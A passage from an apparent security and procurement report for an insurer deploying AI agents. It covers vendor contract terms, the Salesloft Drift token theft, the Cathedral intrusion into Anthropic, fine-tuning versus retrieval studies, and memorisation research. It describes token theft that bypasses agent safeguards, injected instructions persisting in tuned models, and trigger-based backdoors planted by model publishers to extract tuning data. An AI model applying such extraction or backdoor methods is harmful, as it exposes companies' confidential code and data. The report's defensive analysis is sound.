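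The subcontractor must also verify each person's identity, separately from checking for a criminal record, because someone who applies under a stolen name may well have a clean record. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors that people could likewise seek jobs there under false identities to get at its data.

OpenAI's rules keep confidential data out of test environments, so an engineer who wants to try the agent there on old tickets needs masked ones, in which software has replaced names, policy numbers and bank details. Masking is reliable for a field that holds only an account number, but less so for the text of a ticket, where a policyholder may identify herself by mentioning that she lives above the only bakery in her village. Somebody has to check the agent's permissions separately, since a trial can succeed even if they are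 far too broad.

The rules require separation of duties, meaning that no one person controls every step of a sensitive change. At the insurer, the engineer could write a connector and propose its permissions. An employee would then approve the permissions and put the connector into service. The approval step helps only if the employee understands the request well enough to refuse it.

When an engineer leaves the job, the subcontractor has one business day to cut off access. If the customer manages the account, the subcontractor must send notice within two hours. If an engineer leaves at five on a Friday, the notice should arrive by seven, and someone at the insurer has to be there to act on it.

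At handover, the insurer should close the engineer's own account and replace all service accounts, access tokens and passwords from the build. The engineer probably created some of these accounts and tokens, and may still have copies of the passwords. Replacing everything is much easier if somebody kept a list.

These rules bind OpenAI's subcontractors but not its own employees, so the insurer should put equivalent terms in its own contract. Some of the rules protect OpenAI more than its customers. An engineer may not do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's permission, but no such rule covers work for competing insurers. After a security incident, the subcontractor must tell OpenAI within 24 hours and may not tell the customer unless OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it. In its data processing addendum, OpenAI promises to report breaches of personal data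 to customers "without undue delay", but the insurer would do better to ask for a fixed number of hours.

### What may flow back to OpenAI's research

When it launched Frontier, OpenAI said that its engineers connect customers directly to its research staff, and that it learns from deployments how its models need to change. This can benefit customers. If a model keeps confusing the date of a flood with the date of the claim, researchers can fix the problem for everyone. But the insurer needs to know what other information could reach the researchers along with the details of the error.

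OpenAI promises in its services agreement not to use customer content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Its enterprise privacy page contained a similar promise about training models on business customers' data in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's earlier business terms (2023) ruled out using customer content to improve the services, with no exception for consent. Because the newer agreement allows this use with consent, the insurer should decide in advance who may agree on its behalf. Otherwise a project manager who wants better results might sign whatever form the engineer supplies.

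The promise may not cover everything an engineer sees. The 2023 terms defined customer content as what users put into the service and what they get back. An engineer who opens a claim file in the insurer's own archive hasn't put it into an OpenAI product. The insurer would then have to rely on the confidentiality clause, which in the May 2025 version allows each side to use the other's confidential information only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the agreement.

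The addendum, in force since January 2026, gives personal data further protection. OpenAI may process this data only on the customer's instructions and to deliver the service, unless the law requires otherwise. The addendum provides for processing data in de-identified form under US privacy laws only where the customer permits or instructs it, so removing names doesn't automatically make the data available for research.

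"Feedback" is treated very differently. The May 2025 agreement lets OpenAI use any feedback a customer provides without restriction or payment, so the insurer should check how its own contract defines the word. Taken together, the terms suggest the following:

| Information | May it go back to OpenAI's research? |
|---|---|
| What people type into the agent, and its answers | Only if the insurer explicitly agrees |
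| Personal data that OpenAI processes for the insurer | Only on the insurer's instructions |
| The internal claims handbook | Not without the insurer's permission |
| Suggestions that count as "Feedback" | Yes |
| An engineer's general observation about the model | Probably, if it reveals nothing confidential |

General observations are the hardest to control, because engineers can't forget what they learned from a customer. It is harmless for them to report that the model misreads scanned reports, but reporting that insurers like this one reject four in ten burst-pipe claims at first review could reveal a lot to a competitor, even if the insurer isn't named. The insurer could ask engineers to put such lessons in writing and have an employee read them before they are sent.

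OpenAI's *Service Terms* set rules for particular products and override the main agreement where the two conflict. OpenAI has also moved much of its engineering work into a separate company, so the engineers may arrive under a different contract. The insurer should check that this contract contains the same promises about training and confidentiality.

### What a service keeps and whom it shares it with

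AI vendors usually rely on other companies to store or process some of their customers' data. OpenAI publishes a list of these companies, called sub-processors, and customers have 30 days to object to a new one. If OpenAI and the customer can't agree on an alternative, either may end the services that depend on the new sub-processor. The right to object therefore gives little protection to an insurer that has already built its claims handling around those services.

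OpenAI accepts responsibility for its sub-processors' actions, but only within the agreement's limits on liability. A summary of the current agreement by ConductAtlas puts the cap at twelve months of the customer's spending. If the insurer paid $500,000 over the year and a leak exposed 200,000 policyholders, the cap would come to $2.50 per person. (The May 2025 version makes exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.)

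OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days after their agreement ends, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer has agreed otherwise. A customer can also ask a vendor to store less. Under zero data retention, the vendor keeps no copy of prompts and answers once it has processed them. This makes it harder to catch people who misuse a model, because the vendor has no record to check. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

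Retention evidently matters to buyers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi lists data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for a weak third quarter. But zero retention covers only prompts and answers. A vendor whose agent connects to the insurer's systems must also hold the credentials for those connections, which a thief may want more than the prompts and answers.

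### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 an attacker used such credentials to enter many companies' customer databases. The companies used Drift, an AI chat product from the sales-software company Salesloft, and had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another by sending a token with each request instead of the user's password. The attacker obtained the tokens that Drift used for its customers' Salesforce accounts.

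The theft lasted from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025). The attacker first counted the records in each database, then exported large volumes of data, including user details and support cases. The attacker then searched the stolen data for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials that might open further systems. Larsen and colleagues believe the credentials were the main target. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

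The attacker didn't have to hijack an AI model, because anyone with a stolen token can bypass the agent, along with its training, injection filters and any built-in approval steps. If vendor A's support agent holds a token that can read every ticket at the insurer, whoever steals that token can read them all too.

The attacker also had refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires, so short-lived credentials would not have been enough. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's network addresses would have protected Salesforce customers better. Most of the attacker's addresses that Google published belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so the rule would probably have blocked much of the theft.

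The insurer could also set an alert for large exports, because a support agent that normally opens one customer's record at a time has no reason to export 10,000. And the insurer can tell employees and customers not to put passwords in tickets, so that a thief would find less.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

AI vendors depend on outside software too. In early October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former employees of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, told Anthropic that it had entered some of the company's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Its researchers spent several days testing Anthropic's own software before moving on to business tools from other suppliers, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. Cathedral's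 AI agents found a way in through those tools in less than 12 hours.

They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including some about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human-resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral did not get source code or model weights. Cathedral also could not reach customers' conversations with Claude.

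Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off the access the same day. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the weaknesses, and kept the affected services off until their suppliers confirmed the repairs.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both had something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells security services to federal agencies and Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public. Only a full record of what the agents did could settle the argument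 about the rules.

How serious the exposure was depends partly on what one was worried about. Anthropic protected its models and its customers' conversations, which most customers would worry about first. But by its own account, weaknesses in other companies' software exposed some customers' details. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better, though he described third-party connections as an industry-wide problem.

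Even contact details can help someone attack an insurer. An attacker who knows which engineer works on the claims system, and with whom, can write a convincing email asking for a new access token. Notes from a design meeting would help more, since they might describe the connectors and their permissions.

A sub-processor list may not warn the insurer about this risk. OpenAI's list, for instance, covers companies that process personal data on a customer's behalf to provide the service, so it may leave out a tool that the vendor's sales team uses. The insurer can ask its vendors where their engineers keep notes about customers, and can require the vendors to store system designs and credentials only in the insurer's systems.

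Many companies also share the same few AI vendors. In TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*, Heath Mullins of the security company ExtraHop warns that a breach at one vendor becomes a problem for every business that depends on that vendor. The Drift theft had already shown how this happens. Cathedral's intrusion, however, did not spread to Anthropic's customers.

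### A compromised connector

A connector can put its user at risk in two ways. Its supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can add harmful code to the next update, such as code that sends copies of messages elsewhere. Someone can also steal the connector's credentials without changing its code.

Salesloft at first indicated that the token theft affected only customers who used Drift with Salesforce. On 28 August, two days after publishing their report, Larsen and colleagues added that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connected Drift to customers' mailboxes, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, switched off the integration and warned Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

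Google's access setup limited the damage here, because the attacker could reach only mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift. The Salesforce tokens, by contrast, allowed exports from whole customer databases. An insurer that connects one shared claims mailbox would therefore lose much less than one that gives the same connector access to all its employees' mail.

The change in Google's advice is also a reason to replace all of a supplier's credentials as soon as one of its connectors is compromised. A customer that relied on the first announcement and replaced only its Salesforce token would have left the mailbox token in place for several more days.

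Narrow permissions help less against malicious code in a connector, because the code can copy any data that legitimately passes through. The insurer can keep the connector on one version, test each update before installing it, and let the connector contact only the services it needs. This takes work, and delaying updates also delays security fixes. A reasonable compromise is to install urgent fixes quickly and hold back updates that only add features.

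### Safer deployments or deeper dependence

Embedded engineers could prevent many of these mistakes. An engineer who has connected ten claims systems will probably spot a service account with too much access sooner than an employee connecting their first. OpenAI says on its Frontier product page that its engineers help customers put governance into practice and leave behind methods the customers' own teams can use.

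In October, Anthropic (2026) applied the same idea to security, with a programme that sends engineers to organisations defending power grids, water systems and transport networks. Anthropic describes these defenders as experienced but badly short of resources, and extra engineers should help with that. However, the engineers in this programme are there to secure systems, whereas an engineer at the insurer has to get an agent into use, and careful work on permissions can delay the launch.

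Vendors also have a commercial reason to keep their engineers with customers. Mint notes that the engineers could raise revenue by building the labs' models more deeply into customers' operations. In a TechRadar opinion piece, Acceldata's marketing chief describes long reliance on these engineers as a sign of an immature product and suggests judging projects partly by whether customers can manage without help.

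None of these accounts compares security incidents or excessive permissions at companies with and without embedded engineers, or measures how well customers coped after the engineers left. A simple comparison of incidents could still mislead, because companies that bring in outside engineers may be attempting harder projects.

Both claims may be true at different times. An engineer can make the first version of a system safer than the insurer's staff would have, and still leave them unable to maintain it. Two years later, their dependence on the engineer has become a security problem, because nobody dares to close an old vendor account without knowing what would stop working.

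Before making the final payment, the insurer can check for this by switching off every outside engineer's account for two weeks and having its own staff add a connector, narrow an agent's permissions and replace a token as if someone had stolen it. If the staff have to call the vendor for any of these tasks, the handover isn't finished.

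## Fine-tuning on internal code compared with retrieval

Fine-tuning the coding agent's model on internal code made the agent harder to secure, because access checks cannot withhold what a model has learned. The insurer therefore needs to know how much fine-tuning improves the agent's work and whether retrieval would improve it as much.

### Where general models stumble

A company's programs depend on private libraries of functions that its developers wrote for one another. Models learn to program mostly from public code, which doesn't include these functions or programs that use them. It also doesn't show the company's conventions, such as how its developers name things or record errors.

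Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, give an example from a private database program. The models had to fill in the arguments of a logging call, which are the values passed to the function that records errors. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the whole start of the file in its context. It got three of the required arguments right, but left out others, omitted the markers that this program puts around optional values, and took at least 30 seconds. A much smaller model fine-tuned on the repository gave usable values for every required argument in about one second.

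A model given the documentation for a library can still fail most tasks that use it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, gave models an exact description of every function that a task needed. On tasks for one library, this raised the share that Llama 3.1 8B solved at the first attempt from 8.1% to 13.1%. The share rose from 30.0% to 39.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 80 times larger. In one failure, the model passed in a raw array even though the description said that at least one input had to be in the library's own array format.

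### Ways to supply the missing knowledge

Retrieval changes nothing in the model, so the company can add or remove code at any time.

The other methods change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An adapter is a small set of added weights, and the original ones stay fixed. In the most common method, LoRA, a table of weights *W* becomes, apart from a scaling factor,

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

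where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, the setting that Zhang and colleagues used, *B* and *A* contain 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. A company can therefore store many adapters for one model and train each of them fairly cheaply.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. This takes far more memory, and every tuned version is a complete copy of the model.

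In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of raw text or code, as it did in its original training. Fine-tuning in the narrow sense trains the model on tasks paired with good answers. People often call both "fine-tuning", which explains part of the disagreement between the studies below.

### A tuning project from start to finish

Before fine-tuning, the company decides which code the model should imitate. In *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, a study at Tencent, the Chinese company that runs WeChat, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) removed duplicate files and automatically generated code, because a model trained on these learns to repeat boilerplate. Finkler and colleagues suggest also filtering by edit date and by the names of functions that developers should no longer use. The company also has to remove passwords and keys from the training code.

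The next step is to turn the code into training examples. Wang and colleagues joined the files and cut them into blocks of 4,096 tokens. Finkler and colleagues cut the code at "semantic scopes", which are units of meaning such as the arguments of a call or the body of a loop. Each example pairs the preceding code with one of these units and an end marker, so the model learns where to stop as well as what to write.

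Wang and colleagues needed between 3.5 and 41 hours to train each model on a server with eight high-end graphics processors. Finkler and colleagues found that small changes in the settings could cause large swings in quality, and that moving to a new version of the same base model sometimes made the result much worse. A company that upgrades its base model therefore can't assume that the same training procedure will still work.

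The company then tests the model on code that it kept out of training, which should consist of whole files. When Finkler and colleagues trained on other parts of the test files, the scores were better than what developers experienced with new code, because passages within one file are so similar. A stricter test for the insurer would be to train on code written before a certain date and test on changes made after it.

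Finally, the code keeps changing. GitHub's preview tuning service let customers retrain once a week, and each run took many hours. Until the next run, a tuned model has no information about newly added functions and may go on suggesting deleted ones. By contrast, Wang and colleagues built a search index of more than 900,000 pieces of code in two minutes.

### Retrieval ahead at Tencent

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 164,000 internal C++ files. They used 120,000 files both for training and as the collection to search, and took 50,000 tests from 20,000 others. In each test, a model saw 20 lines of code and had to produce the next one. The results are averages over six open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (weights):

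| Method | Next line exactly right |
|---|---|
| Untuned model | 24.8% |
| Retrieval with CodeBERT | 24.2% |
| Retrieval of the definitions of called functions | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 44.2% |
| Retrieval with BM25 | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning and BM25 together | 57.4% |

BM25 is an old search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It probably works well here because internal function names are rare words. CodeBERT, a model that represents each passage as a list of numbers, did no better than picking passages at random. Depending on the search method, retrieval therefore ranges from providing no benefit to being the best single method in the table.

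Retrieval also kept improving as the collection grew. Expanding it from 90,000 to 120,000 files raised BM25's score by about 2.3 percentage points, but fine-tuning's by only 0.35.

Retrieval slows the models down when developers use them. The search took only 11 milliseconds, but five retrieved passages made the input about ten times longer, and the models' output fell from 4,031 tokens per second to 874. Fine-tuning doesn't slow the model down once training is over.

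Much of the same team studied retrieval alone in more depth in *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They tested 26 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, using code retrieved from 1,669 internal WeChat repositories. Three senior developers spent three weeks choosing and annotating 100 functions from production systems for the models to complete. Retrieving similar code helped more than looking up definitions. BM25 and a newer method that compares meaning performed about equally well but found mostly different passages, and combining them worked best for most models.

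This result supports the first study's finding that similar code is the most useful thing to retrieve, and extends it to much larger models and whole functions. But both studies come from the same part of one company, so the second isn't independent confirmation. It also did not compare retrieval with tuning.

### Tuning ahead at IBM

Finkler and colleagues at IBM reached the opposite conclusion. They tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on two private repositories, one with 13 million lines of C and C++ and the other with 1.3 million lines of Java. For comparison, they gave the untuned models the three or five most similar examples from the same material.

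They scored each suggestion by the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into the right answer. The table shows the results for one model, Granite, on the C and C++ repository. It counts only the best opening part of each suggestion and ignores anything the model wrote after that, so lower numbers are better:

| Code to complete | Tests | Untuned | With retrieval | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
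| Arguments of a function call | 80 | 84 | 82 | 42 |
| Logging call | 36 | 347 | 170 | 129 |
| Function body | 16 | 404 | 338 | 321 |
| Body of a loop | 14 | 284 | 301 | 238 |
| Body of an "else" branch | 13 | 186 | 171 | 189 |
| Body of an "if" branch | 14 | 188 | 194 | 229 |

Tuning helped most where the company's code follows a fixed pattern, as in logging. The tuned model did slightly worse than the untuned one on the two kinds of branch, but 13 or 14 tests are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

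The difference is much larger when the score includes the excess text. Without tuning, the model kept writing long after it should have stopped, and a developer would have needed between about 8,600 and 15,100 edits to correct its output, with or without retrieval. The tuned model's output needed between 45 and 1,266. However, ordinary software could remove some of the excess. Most of the pieces in the test end at a closing bracket, so a code editor could cut off any model's suggestion there. Finkler and colleagues did not do this for the untuned models.

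Developers who tried the tuned model preferred it to the untuned model and praised its short, accurate suggestions. They did not compare it with retrieval.

A difference in the tests may explain why the two companies' results seem to conflict. Finkler and colleagues searched the training data to make sure it did not contain the answer to any test. Wang and colleagues describe no such check, so in some of their tests the exact line may have existed in another file, where BM25 could find it. Retrieval works best when there is something to copy. In real work, developers write both new lines and lines that already exist elsewhere, so a test should include both, in proportions that depend on how repetitive the company's code is.

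The search methods differed too. Finkler and colleagues used a general tool for comparing sentences instead of BM25, and the CodeBERT result at Tencent shows how much a poor match between search tool and code can worsen results. Their study therefore shows only that tuning beats a mediocre search, not that it beats retrieval in general.

### Training on the library itself

A company always has its libraries' source code, so training on that seems the obvious way to teach a model to use them. Zhang and colleagues found that it can do serious harm. As stand-ins for private libraries, they chose two public ones from 2024, numba-cuda and ndonnx, that their models barely knew. They wrote 356 tasks with tests and measured how often a model's first attempt passed. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B:

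| What the model received | numba-cuda | ndonnx |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.0% | 23.4% |
| Training on the library's source code | 2.4% | 19.8% |
| Exact documentation in the context | 25.0% | 52.6% |
| Exact documentation and source code in the context | 5.1% | 53.3% |
| Four retrieved usage examples | 31.0% | 41.9% |
| Training on usage examples | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Training on usage examples, plus exact documentation | 38.2% | 56.4% |

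In the training that hurt performance, the model was given a function's name and description and had to write the code inside that function. This teaches a model to write the library, whereas the tests required programs that call it. At Tencent, however, training on raw files nearly doubled the score. Those files came from working systems, so they presumably contained many calls to internal functions, and the test was to predict the next line of the same kind of file. Training on a company's own code can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the code shows the functions in use.

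For numba-cuda, putting source code in the context did almost as much harm as training on it. A company that indexes its repositories for retrieval should probably rank code that calls a function above the code that defines it.

Private libraries often have little existing code that uses them, so Zhang and colleagues had the model write its own training examples. It read the documentation, invented small tasks with solutions, and then combined these into harder ones that needed several functions. Software discarded any solution that did not run or failed its tests, and a model then judged whether the rest made sense. Between 56% and 85% of the solutions that were run failed, so without this check much of the training data would have been faulty.

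Writing and checking 20,000 examples took about a day on eight processors, while training an adapter on them took about 40 minutes. The examples also worked for other models, so a company could reuse its set when it changes models. A Qwen model twice the size improved from 24.6% to 53.2% on ndonnx after training on the examples the smaller model had written.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's general programming skills. After training at Tencent, the average score on HumanEval, a set of 164 general programming tasks, fell from 44.7% to 34.0%. Wang and colleagues recommend retrieval for models that have to do varied work. Zhang and colleagues saw a much smaller loss in Qwen, from 85.4% to 84.0%, perhaps because they trained only an adapter on filtered examples. In their test, retrieval lowered Qwen's score more, to 59.0%, when software added numba-cuda documentation to every request, including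 those unrelated to the library. An agent that decides when to search can avoid this by retrieving only when the task calls for it.

### What companies can buy

In March 2026, Mistral AI's *Introducing Forge* presented a service for training models on a company's own documents and code. Forge covers continued pretraining, fine-tuning for particular tasks, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts. Mistral names Ericsson, the European Space Agency and the chip-equipment maker ASML among its early partners. Companies can run the resulting models on their own infrastructure. Amazon sells a rival service called Nova Forge.

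Mistral designed Forge for coding agents to operate. An agent can generate training examples, choose settings and start training runs from a request in plain English. This makes tuning easier for a company without specialists, but the agent's mistakes can remain in the tuned model. If an injected instruction reached the agent while it was choosing training data, the effect could persist in the model after the task ended.

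On 27 August 2024, GitHub opened a limited beta in which business customers could tune Copilot's code completion on their own repositories (GitHub, 2024). GitHub said retrieval worked well for chat but was too slow for suggestions that appear as a developer types, so it trained LoRA adapters instead. In April 2025 the service was still a preview, with one model per enterprise. GitHub warned in its instructions that tuning might bring little improvement if a company's code was too similar to public code.

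GitHub deleted those instructions from its public documentation between early December 2025 and mid-February 2026, without giving a reason there. GitHub has most likely ended the limited beta that the original announcement still describes. GitHub's *The road to better completions* uses "custom model" differently, for a model that GitHub itself trained to insert code cleanly between existing lines.

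### Agents that search the repository themselves

In all the measurements so far, the model had one attempt and could not look anything up or run its code. A coding agent can open a function's definition, search for code that calls it, run the tests and read the error messages. This should reduce the need for fine-tuning, and the 2026 results offer some indirect evidence that it does.

Zhang and colleagues' models often failed in ways that an agent could detect by running the program. When Qwen had the exact documentation for the numba-cuda tasks, 75% of its programs failed, and 64% stopped with an error. An agent that detects an error may not be able to fix it, but even without feedback between attempts, five independent tries raised the share of tasks with at least one correct program from 25% to 51%.

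Usage examples matter even more, because they are what an agent's search finds. With four retrieved examples, Qwen improved about three-quarters as much as it did with tuning, on both libraries. Llama 3.1 8B, which is weaker at programming, improved 38% as much on ndonnx and 59% as much on numba-cuda. If stronger models make better use of examples, as this comparison suggests, tuning should have an even smaller remaining advantage for a frontier model. However, two small models are weak evidence for that, and none of the four studies tested an agent. Finkler and colleagues leave that to future work.

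Mistral argues instead that agents need custom models to choose the right tools and follow a company's procedures. This is plausible for unwritten procedures, which an agent can't search for, but Mistral's announcement contains no measurements. GitHub's apparent decision to drop its product doesn't settle the question either, because companies drop products for many reasons.

Fine-tuning still has a clear advantage where speed matters. The developers Finkler and colleagues consulted disliked waiting more than a couple of seconds for a suggestion, and an agent that searches, runs tests and retries takes far longer. Fine-tuning also suits rare or proprietary programming languages, which a general model may handle poorly.

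The choice of model also affects an agent's security. A company that tunes a model on its own servers needs an open-weight model, and the two open-weight models in Gray Swan's December tests were far easier to hijack than Google's and Anthropic's. Further training might also weaken whatever resistance a model has to injected instructions, since that resistance is learned and models evidently forget some of what they have learned. Wang and colleagues measured the loss of programming skill but not the loss of this resistance, so the insurer should repeat its injection tests after every retraining.

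The insurer's coding agent repairs faults on a website and can take several minutes over each one, so it doesn't need the speed that tuning offers. The insurer could take the last hundred faults its developers fixed, restore the code as it stood before each repair, and have both the tuned model and an untuned frontier agent with search try to fix them. The tuned model must not have trained on those repairs. If the untuned agent fixes as many faults, the insurer can stop using the tuned model and remove the risk that it might reveal the internal code it was trained on.

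## What a fine-tuned model can reveal, and to whom

If the insurer keeps its fine-tuned model, anyone who can query it might recover some of the internal code it was trained on. How much they recover depends on what the insurer included in the training data and how much of that data they already know.

### What counts as memorised

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data, and extraction is getting those passages out by querying the model. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology, uses a strict test that splits a training passage into an opening of *k* tokens and a continuation. The continuation is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model, given the opening and always choosing its most likely next token, reproduces the continuation exactly.

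The attacker in this test can query the model but can't inspect its weights, and must already know the opening of the code they want to extract. Ordinary use can meet that last condition, because a code editor sends the model the start of a file whenever a developer wants a suggestion. An employee who types the first lines of a common function could receive the rest of a restricted version without intending an attack.

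Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-, 7- and 15-billion-parameter versions of StarCoder2, an open model for code, on 20,000 Java files from public GitHub projects. The files had licences that StarCoder2's developers had excluded from the original training data. Each model went through the files three times. The researchers then gave each model openings of 100 to 250 tokens and checked the next 50 tokens it produced.

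This table shows the share of passages that each model completed exactly from a 100-token opening. The figure in brackets is the gain over the same model before tuning, in percentage points:

| Copies in the tuning data | 3 billion | 7 billion | 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% (+2.5) | 6.1% (+4.2) | 7.5% (+5.2) |
| 2 | 23.7% (+17.2) | 23.8% (+18.1) | 35.2% (+27.7) |
| 3 | 45.1% (+32.9) | 45.0% (+34.8) | 54.4% (+41.7) |
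| More than 3 | 63.1% (+36.8) | 57.8% (+32.9) | 60.9% (+30.9) |

The gains are the better measure of what tuning exposed, because the smallest model could already complete 26.3% of the most-copied passages before tuning. Many of these were probably licence texts, which appear all over the public internet. Of 917 passages sorted by type, the untuned model completed 120, and 107 of those were licences.

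An attacker who knows more of a passage can extract more of the rest. Given the first 250 tokens, the smallest tuned model completed 81.5% of the most-copied passages and the largest completed 88.8%. All these figures are lower bounds on memorisation, because a continuation that differs by a single space counts as a failure.

Completion rates also varied with the type of text. Among passages with three copies, the largest tuned model completed 55% of those containing dictionaries and similar data structures, compared with 39% of those containing program logic. Developers tend to leave server addresses and passwords in configuration files, which often consist of such data structures.

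### Do smaller models leak more?

Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more likely to leak tuning data, and they advise companies to prefer larger ones. Their results support that conclusion only for passages with more than three copies. At every lower level of duplication, the largest model gained more than the smallest, and for unique passages about twice as much.

Which model gained more also depended on the number of epochs. After one epoch, the largest model had gained 24.9 points on the most-copied passages and the smallest had gained 19.6. The smallest model moved ahead in the second epoch.

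A company that removes most repeated code, or trains for only one epoch, therefore has no reason to expect a larger model to leak less. The study covers only one model family, so even its result for heavily copied passages may not hold for other families.

### Extraction by comparing two models

*Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies models fine-tuned on pairs of instructions and responses. The attacker knows all or part of either the instruction or the response and wants the other half of the pair.

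None of 10,000 direct queries to a tuned LLaMA-2 7B model produced a response that exactly matched the training data. But when given the correct response up to a certain point, the model predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time in a sample of 100 queries. Any good model can guess many next tokens, so this doesn't mean that the model had memorised 83% of the data. It does show why exact matches are a poor measure of what a model retains, because one different word near the start can change the rest of the response.

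Li and colleagues' method compares the tuned model's possible responses with those of a base model to find text that the model probably learned during tuning. On code and maths data, this improved on direct questioning by a modest 10% or so on average. The attacker needs the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. Of the 14 AI services that they checked, all but one provided these probabilities or planned to. The insurer can leave them out of its own model's responses.

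These results are compatible with the Delft study. Li and colleagues asked for whole responses, whereas Salerno and colleagues gave the model a long, exact opening and asked for the next 50 tokens. Even with that opening, fine-tuning added only a few percentage points for unique passages.

### A base model that its supplier has tampered with

A company that tunes an open-weight model has to trust whoever published it. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a publisher can prepare a model to reveal data that a company later tunes it on. The publisher only needs query access to the tuned model to collect that data.

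Researchers prepared four models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on sets of 5,000 queries with responses. In practical settings, where the attacker didn't know how the queries began, they recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. When the attacker knew the opening words and could make many more attempts, the figure rose to 94.9%.

The preparation did not noticeably reduce the models' general performance. Tuning through an adapter, compressing the weights and adding safety training all failed to prevent the leak, and training for more epochs made the leak worse. A customer can't rely on testing a model for this weakness before using it, because the publisher can make the model respond only to a trigger that nobody else would guess.

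One change to the training stopped the attack. Training adjusts a model to reduce its prediction errors, and some popular tools count errors on both the query and the response. When Zhang and colleagues counted only errors on the response, the average overlap between the model's output and real queries fell from 29.8% to 5.2%. An untampered model tuned in the usual way scored 13.4%.

This doesn't help a company that trains on raw code, because raw code has no separate query to leave out and the model has to predict every token. Zhang and colleagues tested only queries with responses, so the size of the risk for raw code is unknown.

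The experiments show what a publisher could do, but not that any publisher has done it. The insurer's coding agent is also internal, so the publisher of its base model can't query it directly. But the orchestrator copies policyholders' messages into repair jobs, and some of the agent's code ends up on a public website. An outsider could therefore query the model through a message and read its output in the published code. Keeping the messages out of repair jobs would remove both this risk and the risk of injection.

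### Secrets and duplicates in the training data

Companies can reduce what a model could reveal by cleaning its training data first. Secret-scanning software searches code for passwords, access tokens and keys, usually by looking for known formats or random-looking strings. It will probably find a cloud provider's key, which has a fixed format, but it may miss a password based on a pet's name.

The insurer should therefore also replace every password and key that has ever been in the repositories it trains on, because a model that reveals an expired password does little harm. The scan has to cover everything that goes into training, including comments, test data and old versions of files.

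Scanning doesn't protect business secrets, because they have no fixed format. Bhatt and colleagues point out that confidential company data goes far beyond personal details and includes internal policies and strategic plans. The insurer's most sensitive code may be the function that flags claims that look fraudulent, and a scanner would not distinguish it from any other function.

Deduplication removes repeated text, but the Delft study doesn't show how much this helps. Although the smallest model gained almost 15 times as much on the most-copied passages as on unique ones, the two groups contain different passages, and the most-copied ones were easier to predict even before tuning. A standard licence, for example, is still easy to guess after the extra copies are removed. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to train one model on several copies of a passage and another on a single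 copy of it.

When deduplicating training data, a company that wants to prevent memorisation should look for near-identical passages as well as identical files. Removing identical files leaves in every copy of a function that developers have pasted into 20 different files, and a search for identical passages misses a copy in which someone has renamed a variable.

### Differential privacy and its cost

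Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Suppose *D* and *D*′ are two sets of training data that differ in a single example, and *M*(*D*) is the model that training produces from *D*. Training is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

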